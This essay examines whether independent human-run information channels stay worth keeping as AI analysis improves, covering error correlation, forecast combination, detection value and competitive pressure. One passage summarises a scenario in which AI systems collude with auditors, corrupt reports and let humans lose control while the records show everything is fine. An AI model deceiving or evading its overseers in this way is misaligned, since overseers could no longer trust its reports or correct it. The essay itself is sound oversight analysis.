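# Can human-run information channels survive competition from better AI analysis?

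## What counts as an independent information channel

Organisations that use AI to monitor their surroundings can also keep a second source of information that does not depend on the AI, such as human analysts, inspectors, informants, older instruments or conventional models. The second source is usually slower and more expensive, and often less accurate.

An emergency agency, for example, can assess hurricane damage with AI or by sending inspectors from house to house. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes an AI system from Texas A&M University that assessed 415 buildings from drone photographs in about 18 minutes during the responses to Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Users from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have since trained on the university's damage-assessment AI, according to Texas A&M Stories'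 *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). The inspectors' report will arrive days later and cost more. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food-aid agency, says assessments with one of its AI tools cost 77 per cent less than manual ones, as reported in Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). The agency would therefore need a reason other than speed or cost to pay for inspectors.

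Inspectors can find out things that a picture from above cannot show, such as whether someone is alive under the rubble. They can also catch errors that may not be apparent from the AI's own output, but only if whatever misled the AI has not misled them too.

### Channels and common causes

An information channel is the whole route by which facts reach a decision-maker, from collection through transmission and analysis to reporting. All four steps count, not just the analysis, where the AI is used. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) describes an example from Pennsylvania after Debby. The state emergency agency directed a local company to photograph Tioga County from a crewed aircraft. One flight produced 456 gigabytes of images, which went to the agency and then to Texas A&M researchers for analysis. Because the flight's main purpose was to photograph the flooded Tioga River, a damaged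 house well away from the river might not appear in the images, in which case even a better AI could not detect it from them.

In a human-run channel, people collect and judge the information without relying on the AI system that the channel is meant to check. A non-AI channel uses instruments or conventional models and no machine-learned analysis, whether or not people run it. Some channels fit both definitions, but a river gauge that triggers an alarm at a fixed height is a non-AI channel that isn't human-run, and an analyst who interviews refugees through a translation program unrelated to the AI being checked works in a human-run channel that contains some AI. In asset management, *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends mixing AI agents with deterministic optimisers, conventional programs whose behavior does not depend on a language model, to reduce the risk that correlated AI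 errors turn 21 apparently different investment methods into "a single hidden bet".

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job that one could normally do alone. Two pumps on a cooling circuit are redundant, but a single flood can disable both. The flood is a common-cause failure, meaning one fault or deception that disables or misleads several supposedly separate channels together. Nuclear engineers run an international data exchange on such failures. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are rare but can badly reduce the availability of a plant's safety systems. Information channels face a further difficulty because some common causes are deliberate. For example, a forger can send the same false document to every analyst who might believe it.

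### Second sources and approval steps

Many organisations respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to approve its recommendations. An approver who sees only what the AI reports is not a second source, because they add no new facts.

Suppose the AI reports that a bridge is standing when it is gone, and recommends sending ambulances across it. The approver may usefully notice that the recommendation contradicts an earlier page, breaks a rule, or ignores the weight of an ambulance, but cannot notice that the bridge is gone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a term for what a good approver brings, an "informed customer" capability, which its glossary defines as a clear knowledge and understanding of the product or service supplied. Here the product is the AI's report, and understanding the report doesn't tell the approver whether the bridge is standing.

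Some human checks do more than approve an AI's analysis but still don't count as a second information channel. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a drone exercise in which the AI took an average of three and a half minutes to assess a site. A manual assessment of all the captured imagery found damage at 31 of 320 buildings. A check like this can show that the AI misread a roof, but it can't reveal damage the drone never photographed, because both analyses use the same imagery.

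A true second channel can also lose its independence. Once inspectors start copying the AI's figures into their forms, the inspection becomes a nominal check, a second channel that still officially exists but no longer provides a separate judgement.

### Five tests of independence

Independence is the degree to which two channels share no data, equipment, staff, supplier or incentive that could make both wrong at once. The IAEA's definition of independent equipment, a good starting point, requires that the equipment be unaffected both by the operation or failure of other equipment and by the event it is there to deal with. People tend to overlook the second condition. Inspectors who report by mobile phone may be independent of the AI on most days but lose that independence when a hurricane takes down the masts.

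For information channels, five tests cover most of the ground:

1. Separate raw data. Did anyone collect the facts a second time, or do both channels start from the same photographs, files or intercepts?
2. Separate equipment and communications. Could one broken sensor, or one intruder in the network, corrupt both?
3. Separate analysts. Does somebody reach a judgement before seeing the other channel's?
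4. Separate supplier. Does one company build, train or update both?
5. Separate incentives. Would the same people gain if both channels were wrong in the same way?

Few real channels pass or fail all five outright. Error correlation measures part of the result. It runs from -1 to 1 and shows how far two sources tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that when copies of the same language model forecast the same events, their errors correlated at about 0.68. At that level, ten copies have about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy working alone, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

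The number does not replace the tests, because two channels can make independent errors on ordinary cases for years and still depend on a single cable that an attacker could cut.

### Three cases

Consider an analyst who reads AI summaries, a second AI bought from another company, and an inspector who visits the site.

| Test | Analyst reading AI summaries | Second AI, another company | Inspector on site |
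|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Shared | Usually shared | Separate |
| Equipment and communications | Shared | Partly separate | Separate, if the inspector brings instruments and reports directly |
| Analysts | A separate mind, but one that starts from the AI's selection | A separate model with similar training | Separate |
| Supplier | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Incentives | Depends on who sets the analyst's targets | Depends on the contracts | Separate, if the site does not pay |

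The analyst who works from an AI's summary may look like a human-run channel but isn't one, because the analyst can't tell if the AI left a document out. Opening a random sample of the original files would help a good deal and take little effort, though the analyst would still depend on whoever collected them.

A second AI is the most tempting of the three because it is nearly as fast as the first. It also has the most evidence, which is not encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this similarity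 may come from faulty answer keys, which mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. But if even part of it is real, a second AI becomes less independent as both AIs improve.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are a couple of generations old, and the measure probably overstates how alike they are, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, but the gap is still wide. Voting does not remove the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. At least one of the fifteen had the right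 answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

A second AI can still be useful, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Software engineers have long tried to gain reliability by running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 human programmers at two universities and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the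 circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Yet voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting removed errors that only one program made but could leave shared errors in place, and the worst trio still failed on 419 inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across 224 programming problems, groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved about 44 per cent of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed. When a single model wrote all the programs in a group, the share fell below 30 per cent.

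So a separate supplier helps somewhat, perhaps half as much as a buyer might hope. But all the models in a given study worked from the same questions or the same specification. A second AI with its own sensors would do better on the raw-data test, and these results don't rule out that it would be a much better check.

Nuclear accounting shows why the inspector does well. The IAEA distinguishes a book inventory, which is the last physical count adjusted for every recorded change since, from a physical inventory, which adds up measurements and estimates of the material present. If nobody recorded a removal, re-adding the book inventory gives the same wrong total, while weighing the material exposes the gap. Under the IAEA's definition, though, the facility's operator takes the physical inventory, so the count passes the raw-data test but fails the incentives test. That is a reason to send an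 inspector who works for someone other than the operator.

Human informants can supply the same sort of missing fact. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, imagines a state that hides its real telephone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes. An eavesdropper would get the content of every call but couldn't tell which ones were real. An agent inside the government may know that a particular call took place, even without knowing what was said. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, advocates for human intelligence, but he concedes that informants can use AI to invent plausible reports. He also suggests using AI to vet informants, which may well be sensible but makes part of the human-run channel depend on AI. Inspectors can likewise lose their independence unnoticed if an AI chooses which sites they visit or condenses their reports before anyone reads them.

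### Why control of the reports matters

In *ai and expertise*, an article for the CIA's in-house study centre, Martin describes intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers of their "senses and sense-making". Decision-makers who delegate both keep the power to decide, but will choose whatever the reports make reasonable. A governor may have sole authority to order an evacuation, but won't order one if every report says that the dam is sound. Whoever controls all the reports can therefore steer a decision that someone else formally makes. That could be the AI's supplier, an intruder, a faction within the organisation, or an AI system whose aims have diverged from those of its users. Honest errors in the reports can also misdirect the decision, without anyone intending it.

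In April 2026 the CIA disclosed its first intelligence report written without human involvement (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that humans would continue to make the important decisions (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). The planned AI assistants would help analysts draft assessments and verify findings. Human spies still gather much of the material, so the agency is a long way from having only one channel. But if one system did both the drafting and the verifying, leaving decisions to humans would offer less protection than it seems to.

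"Another (outer) alignment failure story", a 2021 scenario by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes a world in which machines take over factories, investment and defence, and people can judge them only by results. In early failures, a financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and defending drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while corrupting the messages that would have reported it. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors, consulting satellites, and adding cameras to watch the existing ones.

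For a time this works. But the world grows too complicated for people to follow, and machines start to build and maintain the sensors and communications too. People can only find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons by asking another machine. Some AI auditors report that all is well, and others, trained to be sceptical, always report a danger that they cannot explain. No country can halt the process alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. In the end the systems for detecting problems fail, and people are dead or powerless while the records show that everything is fine.

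Christiano says this outcome is worse than he expects, mainly because he thinks people will have more time to solve the problem than they do in the story. When a reader asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't expose the plot to earn a reward, Christiano replied that one would if it could explain the danger in terms people understood, but that he assumed in the story that it could not. That is a large assumption, but the earlier part of the story depends on much weaker ones. The number of sensors keeps rising while, with little notice, they stop passing the second and fourth tests, on equipment and supplier, even though nobody decides to abolish independent checks.

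Whether the second source is worth keeping depends on how accurate it is, how far its errors correlate with the AI's, and how much harm an undetected failure would do. Even if it is worth keeping, competitors may drop it, because an agency that is right to wait days for its inspectors may still lose ground to one that doesn't wait. Intelligence agencies already feel this pressure. Schlickenmaier warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the US intelligence community risks becoming obsolete unless it changes. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and that "we have to move fast", as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

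## What a less accurate second source is still worth

A second source can be worth paying for in two ways. Combining it with the AI can make everyday estimates more accurate, which is its averaging value. It can also reveal that the AI has failed or that someone has corrupted it, and its detection value is the expected loss this avoids. A source can be good at detecting these problems even if it adds nothing to everyday accuracy. As AI improves, the averaging value shrinks quickly, but the detection value may not shrink at all.

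### Averaging value

Suppose an AI and a team of inspectors each estimate how many houses a flood has damaged. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they don't run too high or too low on average, but both contain errors. Call the typical size of the AI's errors a (technically, their standard deviation), the typical size of the inspectors' errors h, and the correlation between the two r. If an agency gives the inspectors a weight of w and the AI the remaining 1 − w, the error variance of the combined estimate, which is its average squared error, is

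(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

The formula goes back to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that a combination with these weights never has a larger error variance than the better of the two sources. Substituting the weight back in shows that the gain, as a share of the AI's own error variance, is (a − r·h)² / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h).

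The table shows this calculation for inspectors whose errors are twice as large as the AI's, and then after the AI becomes twice as accurate.

| AI's errors (a) | Inspectors' errors (h) | Correlation (r) | Best weight on inspectors | Error variance, AI alone | Error variance, combined | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.94 | 6% |
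| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 6% |

Averaging in estimates from inspectors who are half as accurate as the AI still cuts the error variance by a fifth if their errors are unrelated to the AI's. A correlation of 0.25 reduces that gain to 6 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 eliminates it. Progress in AI also shrinks the gain. If the AI's errors halve and remain unrelated to the inspectors', its error variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and the inspectors cut that by only about 6 per cent. The absolute reduction they provide is then less than a tenth of what it was, even though they are as accurate as before.

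The gain from averaging vanishes when the correlation r equals a/h. The inspectors' estimate is then statistically equivalent to the AI's estimate plus noise, so the gap between the two doesn't help show which way the AI has erred. A better AI lowers this threshold. With a = 0.5, a correlation of only 0.25 makes the inspectors' estimate useless for averaging.

Above the threshold, the best weight on the inspectors' count is negative. At r = 0.75, the inspectors tend to repeat the AI's errors, on average one and a half times as large. If the AI counts 100 damaged houses and the inspectors count 120, the AI has probably overcounted too, and the best estimate is 95.

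Few agencies should try this. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that anyone using a negative weight needs to know the correlation accurately, or they may badly underestimate their remaining uncertainty. Statisticians often forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) says this is equivalent to scaling back the estimated variances and covariances of the forecasts concerned. With only two sources, forbidding a negative weight means ignoring the inspectors' number.

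Even when the inspectors' forecast deserves a positive weight, the agency has to estimate that weight from past records. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) shows that this adds to the error of the combined forecast by the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If errors follow a bell curve and neither source changes, an agency whose two sources have an error correlation of 0.25 needs about 17 past floods with known outcomes before using its estimated weight does better than ignoring the inspectors. At a correlation of 0.4 it needs about 86, and the supplier will probably have replaced the AI long before then. Forecasters often avoid estimating weights by taking a simple average, but that works best when the sources are about equally good. Here, even with uncorrelated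 errors, a simple average would have an error variance of 1.25, a quarter higher than the AI's alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often combine the sources by judgement rather than by formula. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the marginal value of a source as how much it improves the best decision possible with the information already available. They study what an AI adds to a person, but the definition applies equally well to what a person adds to an AI.

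How much a second source adds depends on the decision at stake, which the averaging formula leaves out. In one example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. Even a much weaker doctor, who caught only half of cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy people, would raise the chance from 6.5 to 41 per cent by agreeing with the AI.

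To represent shared knowledge, Amin and colleagues assume that both sources draw on a common pool of equally informative clues. They define overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. An AI whose errors are half the size of the inspectors' has four times as many clues, say 40 to their 10. If the two have no clues in common, their errors are uncorrelated. If the AI has five of the inspectors' ten clues, the correlation is 0.25. If it has all ten, the correlation is 0.5 and averaging gains nothing. In this model, then, the rule r = a/h describes the case where the AI has all the inspectors' clues.

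This also suggests that inspectors could easily improve the result by passing on the clues the AI lacks, rather than just their final estimate. When they hold five such clues, averaging their final estimate with the AI's cuts the error variance by 6 per cent. If they pass on the five clues themselves, so that nobody has to separate them from the five the AI already has, the variance falls by 11 per cent.

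People are bad at making that separation. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, among others, have found experimental evidence of correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. Someone who does this would give the inspectors a weight of 0.2 whatever the overlap. Compared with using the AI alone, that weight cuts the error variance by 4 per cent if the correlation is 0.25, but raises it by 12 per cent if the correlation is 0.5. Amin and colleagues show that, because of the same mistake, a weak AI assistant worsens a person's decisions when the person already has more than half of its clues.

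They also conclude that "automation is inevitable" if AI keeps improving but people don't get better at using it. Once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than a person who consults it and counts the evidence twice. For example, if the person has half of the AI's clues and background knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence, the AI does better alone once its precision (one divided by its error variance) exceeds the person's by about 40 per cent.

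That conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the people in the model never learn. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a person who combined the sources correctly would always add something. The harm therefore comes from combining information badly, and an organisation could avoid much of it by letting software weight the sources, if it had good enough records to estimate the overlap.

The AI might also run out of evidence before it becomes accurate enough to beat a person who uses both sources. Suppose it can read 50 clues in files and images, and inspectors on the ground can gather 50, with only five clues in both sets. Suppose also that the error variance from background knowledge alone is 1, and that each set of clues is as precise as that knowledge. An AI that reads all its clues reduces the error variance to 0.50. A person who uses both sources, and naively treats them as independent,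 reduces it to 0.36. To beat that person, the AI alone would need almost six times the precision that its files and images allow, and with no overlap it could never win. New sensors could give the AI access to more clues, as Amin and colleagues note, so the inspectors' advantage may not last.

The model's most important omission is that its AI never fails. The AI makes random errors of a steady size, but it never breaks down and nobody feeds it forged documents, so in the model a second source has no value for detecting failures. Amin and colleagues may well be right that AI alone will eventually give the smallest average error in many fields, but that wouldn't settle whether to keep the inspectors, because average error doesn't measure their value in detecting such failures.

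All these calculations require some idea of how the errors correlate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what a person can safely do without knowing this. The person in the model knows their own record and can see how closely the AI's predictions match their own, but doesn't know how well the AI tracks the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI tracks the truth at least a little, some small weight on the AI is guaranteed to help. If the errors may be positively correlated, there is a guarantee only when the person's own signal is noisy enough.

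Now reverse the roles, so that the AI has the known record and the inspectors are the uncertain addition. The condition becomes

largest possible covariance of the errors < smallest possible covariance of the inspectors' estimates with the truth × share of the variation in the AI's estimates that is noise

As the AI improves, the last term approaches zero, and so does the shared error an agency can tolerate. Human and AI errors also usually seem to be positively correlated, since Byun and Wilder measured correlations of 0.963 and 0.216 between them in two sets of forecasts. An agency that can't estimate the correlation will therefore struggle to show that its inspectors improve everyday accuracy, even if they do.

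### Detection value

Averaging assumes that both sources are working normally. Detection value comes from the occasions when the AI isn't. Without a second source, the organisation suffers the full loss each time the AI fails. With one, it avoids some of that loss whenever the second source notices in time. The expected saving is

detection value = chance that the AI fails or someone corrupts it × chance that the second source notices × loss avoided

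Suppose the AI has a 1 per cent chance of serious failure each year, the inspectors would notice 40 per cent of such failures, and noticing one would save $500 million. Detecting failures is then worth 0.01 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $2 million a year. But an organisation that wouldn't bear the loss has less reason to pay to prevent it.

False alarms and running costs must be subtracted from that figure. If the inspectors cost $1 million a year and raise two false alarms, each costing $100,000 to investigate, they are still worth $800,000 a year. But if the chance of failure is 0.1 per cent, the detection value is only $200,000, and the inspectors cost more than they save. Few organisations could confidently say which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth, which seriously weakens any argument for a second source that relies on rare disasters.

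The AI's everyday accuracy does not appear in the formula, though it may affect the terms indirectly. A more accurate AI might also break down less often, but as more decisions come to depend on it, attackers have more reason to corrupt it and an unnoticed failure can do more damage. The product could therefore rise or fall.

An agency is also more likely to notice an intruder when the everyday errors of its two sources are correlated. Suppose again that the inspectors' errors are twice as large as the AI's, and that an intruder shifts the AI's estimate by five units. The agency raises an alarm whenever the two estimates differ by more than twice the usual spread of their differences. If errors follow a bell curve, it has a 59 per cent chance of catching the intruder when the errors are uncorrelated, 69 per cent when the correlation is 0.25, and 81 per cent when it is 0.5. Inspectors with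 a correlation of 0.5 were useless for averaging, but they give the best chance of detection of the three cases. Errors that both sources make cancel out when the agency compares the estimates, which leaves less random variation to mask the intruder's shift. A more accurate AI also reduces this variation, and halving its errors raises the chance from 59 to 66 per cent when there is no correlation.

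With these chances, about one comparison in 22 produces a false alarm. If the agency waits for a difference of three times the usual spread, false alarms fall to one in 370, but the chance of catching the intruder when errors are uncorrelated drops to 22 per cent.

All of this assumes that the intruder reaches only the AI. If the same forgery also fools the inspectors, both estimates move together and don't trigger an alarm. This can happen even if their everyday errors have a low correlation.

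### Redundancy and its critics

The theory behind second sources comes from computing. In 1956 John von Neumann proposed building dependable computers from unreliable vacuum tubes by feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. His insight, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), was that a system could be more reliable than its parts. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) show that if three machines fail independently and each works with probability R, a majority works with probability 3R² − 2R³. With R at 0.999, the chance of failure falls from one in a thousand to three in a million.

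In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to public administration, where reformers usually treated duplication as waste. He argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" would have no way to detect its own errors (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). He also thought duplication could be affordable, because "arithmetic increases in redundancy" produce geometric increases in reliability (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). If each channel fails independently one time in 25, two will fail together one time in 625, and three one time in 15,625. Jonathan Bendor developed the theory further in *Parallel Systems*, his 1985 book on redundancy in government.

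The geometric increase depends on failures being independent, and often they aren't. Downer describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered this practically impossible, since a single engine failure was already rare. When the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down in 1996, it passed control to an identical backup, which had shut down for the same reason.

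A second channel is useful even if it is only partly independent of the first. Suppose each of two channels fails one time in 25, and a quarter of those failures have a cause that disables both. The two then fail together roughly one time in 90. If their failures were fully independent, that would fall to one time in 625, but it is still a large improvement on a single channel's one in 25. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would help very little.

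Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common external cause. In information channels, the two kinds need different remedies. An inspector can avoid copying the AI's mistake by recording a judgement before seeing the AI's report, but this will not help if a forger has deceived both of them.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, made the best-known case against relying on redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities, but Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. One reason, in a passage quoted by fs.blog, is that extra components can "inadvertently create a catastrophic common-mode error" (also called a common-cause failure). For example, an extra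 guard might be working for terrorists.

Extra components also add complexity and can cause harm. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent. With four, it is 3.9 per cent, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine. Boeing used the same reasoning, with much lower probabilities of failure, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines. A second information channel can also do damage when it fails, perhaps by prompting a needless evacuation or by giving an intruder another way into the network.

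Another of Sagan's objections is that people may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking, which he calls social shirking. The design writer Don Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He notes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. His explanation is plausible, but ten reviewers might have missed the error too.

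The harm from shirking depends on how much each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that nobody had published data on this. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn found that this doesn't happen if each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, which he considers more plausible. Sagan's concern is mainly with large forces, though. Even on his assumptions, a second guard raises the chance that at least one does the job from 75 to 84 per cent, and on Bunn's it rises to 87 per cent. A second guard would lower that chance only if each guard's effectiveness fell from 75 to below 50 per cent.

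Inspectors may put in less effort when they work alongside an AI. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) starts from the idea that a person's effort in a redundant system depends on how reliable they think the rest of it is. If so, a better AI could weaken the inspectors' check on it. If their chance of noticing a failure fell from 40 to 10 per cent, their detection value would fall from $2 million to $500,000.

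Overcompensation, Sagan's term for taking more risks because a backup exists, could be worse still. Suppose the agency avoids the whole $500 million loss whenever inspectors notice a failure. Without inspectors, a 1 per cent annual chance of failure costs $5 million a year on average. If the agency hires inspectors and feels safe enough to adopt a less well-tested AI with a 2 per cent annual chance of failure, the 60 per cent of failures that the inspectors miss cost an average of $6 million a year. The agency is then $1 million a year worse off, even before counting the inspectors' pay.

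Researchers have not settled how often such things happen. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Yellman argued that an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn suggested finding out by experiment. American nuclear facilities already staged mock attacks, which could show how well guard forces of different sizes performed. An agency could do something similar by secretly altering a few of the AI's reports and counting how often its inspectors noticed. The result would be better than a guess but probably too optimistic, because inspectors who know that a test is under way will try harder than usual, and a real attacker may think of something that the testers did not.

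### When the two sources disagree

A disagreement between two sources is useful only if someone acts on it. That is difficult, because the disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong but not which one. Computer engineers face the same limit. Saltzer and Kaashoek explain that a simple parity check, which adds one extra bit to a piece of data, can detect any single error but lacks the information to correct it.

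A third source makes a majority vote possible. But Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that if two of the three fail in the same way, the vote will accept the wrong answer and mark the working source as the one needing repair. An agency with two similar AIs and one team of inspectors faces this risk.

Officials may also learn from experience to ignore the inspectors. In the earlier example, the AI fails once a century and the inspectors notice 40 per cent of failures, so they raise a true alarm about once in 250 years. At two false alarms a year, they raise 500 for every true one. An official who always sides with the AI will almost always be right, but the agency will then get nothing for the money it spends on inspectors.

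Both versions of this mistake have occurred in aviation. Before the volcanic ash incident, airlines taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1989 the pilot of a British Midland 737 responded to trouble in one engine by shutting down the other, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. According to Downer, vibration gauges indicated the error, but the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

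Officials can investigate before deciding whom to believe. If an alarm has a 1 in 500 chance of being real and $500 million is at stake, it is worth spending up to about $1 million to find out. Another survey flight for $50,000 would be well worth the money, even though it will almost certainly confirm that the AI was right, but a $5 million evacuation of a town would not. A less accurate second source is therefore most useful to an organisation that can investigate cheaply and is willing to check hundreds of false alarms.

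When the two sources disagree and there is no time to investigate, the decision depends on which mistake would be worse. If the AI reports that a bridge is standing and an inspector reports that it is gone, an ambulance driver can take a longer route without knowing who is right. A commander who receives conflicting reports of incoming missiles may have no option that is safe whichever report is right.

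## Why competition pushes organisations to drop second sources

An organisation may drop a second source even when the source is worth the money and time it takes. The argument that competition causes this has four premises. First, keeping the source takes money or time now. Second, its main benefit, catching a failure, comes rarely. Third, rivals and customers penalise the organisation for the added expense or delay before any failure occurs. Fourth, when a failure does occur, outsiders bear part of the loss. Not every organisation meets all four conditions, and some would drop the source even without a rival.

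### Who pays and who loses

In the earlier example, an organisation's AI had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. Inspectors would notice 40 per cent of failures and save $500 million each time, so their detection value was $2 million a year. Suppose the organisation is a firm and the inspectors cost it $3 million a year, including the cost of false alarms. Keeping them loses the firm $1 million a year, so it drops them.

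Suppose each failure would also do $1 billion of harm to outsiders, such as families living below a dam that the AI monitors, and that noticing the failure would prevent this too. The inspectors are then worth 0.01 × 0.4 × $1.5 billion, or $6 million a year, to society. That is twice what they cost, but the firm still saves money by dropping them.

A monopoly would also have dropped the inspectors, because it too would bear only part of the loss. The firm would keep them if it had to bear at least $750 million of the $1.5 billion. It may bear even less than its own $500 million share, because a company can't lose more than it has. If the firm's assets are worth $100 million, detection by the inspectors is worth only $400,000 a year to its owners.

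Competition matters more when the source would pay for itself. Suppose the inspectors cost $1.2 million a year, again including false alarms, and keeping them gains the firm an average of $800,000 a year. The firm has sales of $100 million and would make a profit of $3 million without inspectors, or $1.8 million with them. A rival without inspectors can cut its prices by 2 per cent and still make $1 million in a normal year. If the firm matches that price, it loses $200,000. Going without inspectors is a mistake on average, since the rival gives up $2 million of detection value to save $1.2 million. But that average includes a disaster that probably won't happen for decades, while customers see the lower price immediately.

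The pressure depends on the cost relative to the size of the business. For a company with sales of $10 billion, $1.2 million is about a hundredth of 1 per cent, and no rival could win many customers by saving it. Delay can be a bigger problem for a company of that size. An insurer that waits three days for an inspector may lose customers to one that settles claims in an hour.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies with strict human oversight will probably be at a significant disadvantage and may become uncompetitive. They add that employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow wage and safety rules, while AI carries few equivalent costs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expect competitors to outpace anyone who refuses to let AI guide their decisions. Neither work measures the disadvantage.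 The claim is plausible when decisions have to wait for the human-run channel, but it seems too strong when a cheap channel runs alongside the AI and interrupts only when it finds something wrong.

### What failure-free years teach

If the chance of failure is 1 per cent each year, about 90 per cent of the firms that drop their inspectors will see no failure in the next ten years. Each of these firms will have saved $3 million a year, or $30 million in total, and its managers may well conclude that the inspectors were a waste of money.

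Ten years without a failure are poor evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a manager initially thinks the annual chance of failure is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After ten years without a failure, the manager should still give the higher figure a 48 per cent probability, because such a decade was likely at either rate.

Comparing firms gives only weak evidence of whether inspectors prevent disasters. Firms with inspectors also have disasters, because the inspectors miss 60 per cent of failures. Over ten years, about six of 100 firms with inspectors would suffer a failure that nobody noticed in time, compared with about ten of 100 firms without them. Few industries have 200 similar firms to compare, and even in those that do, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

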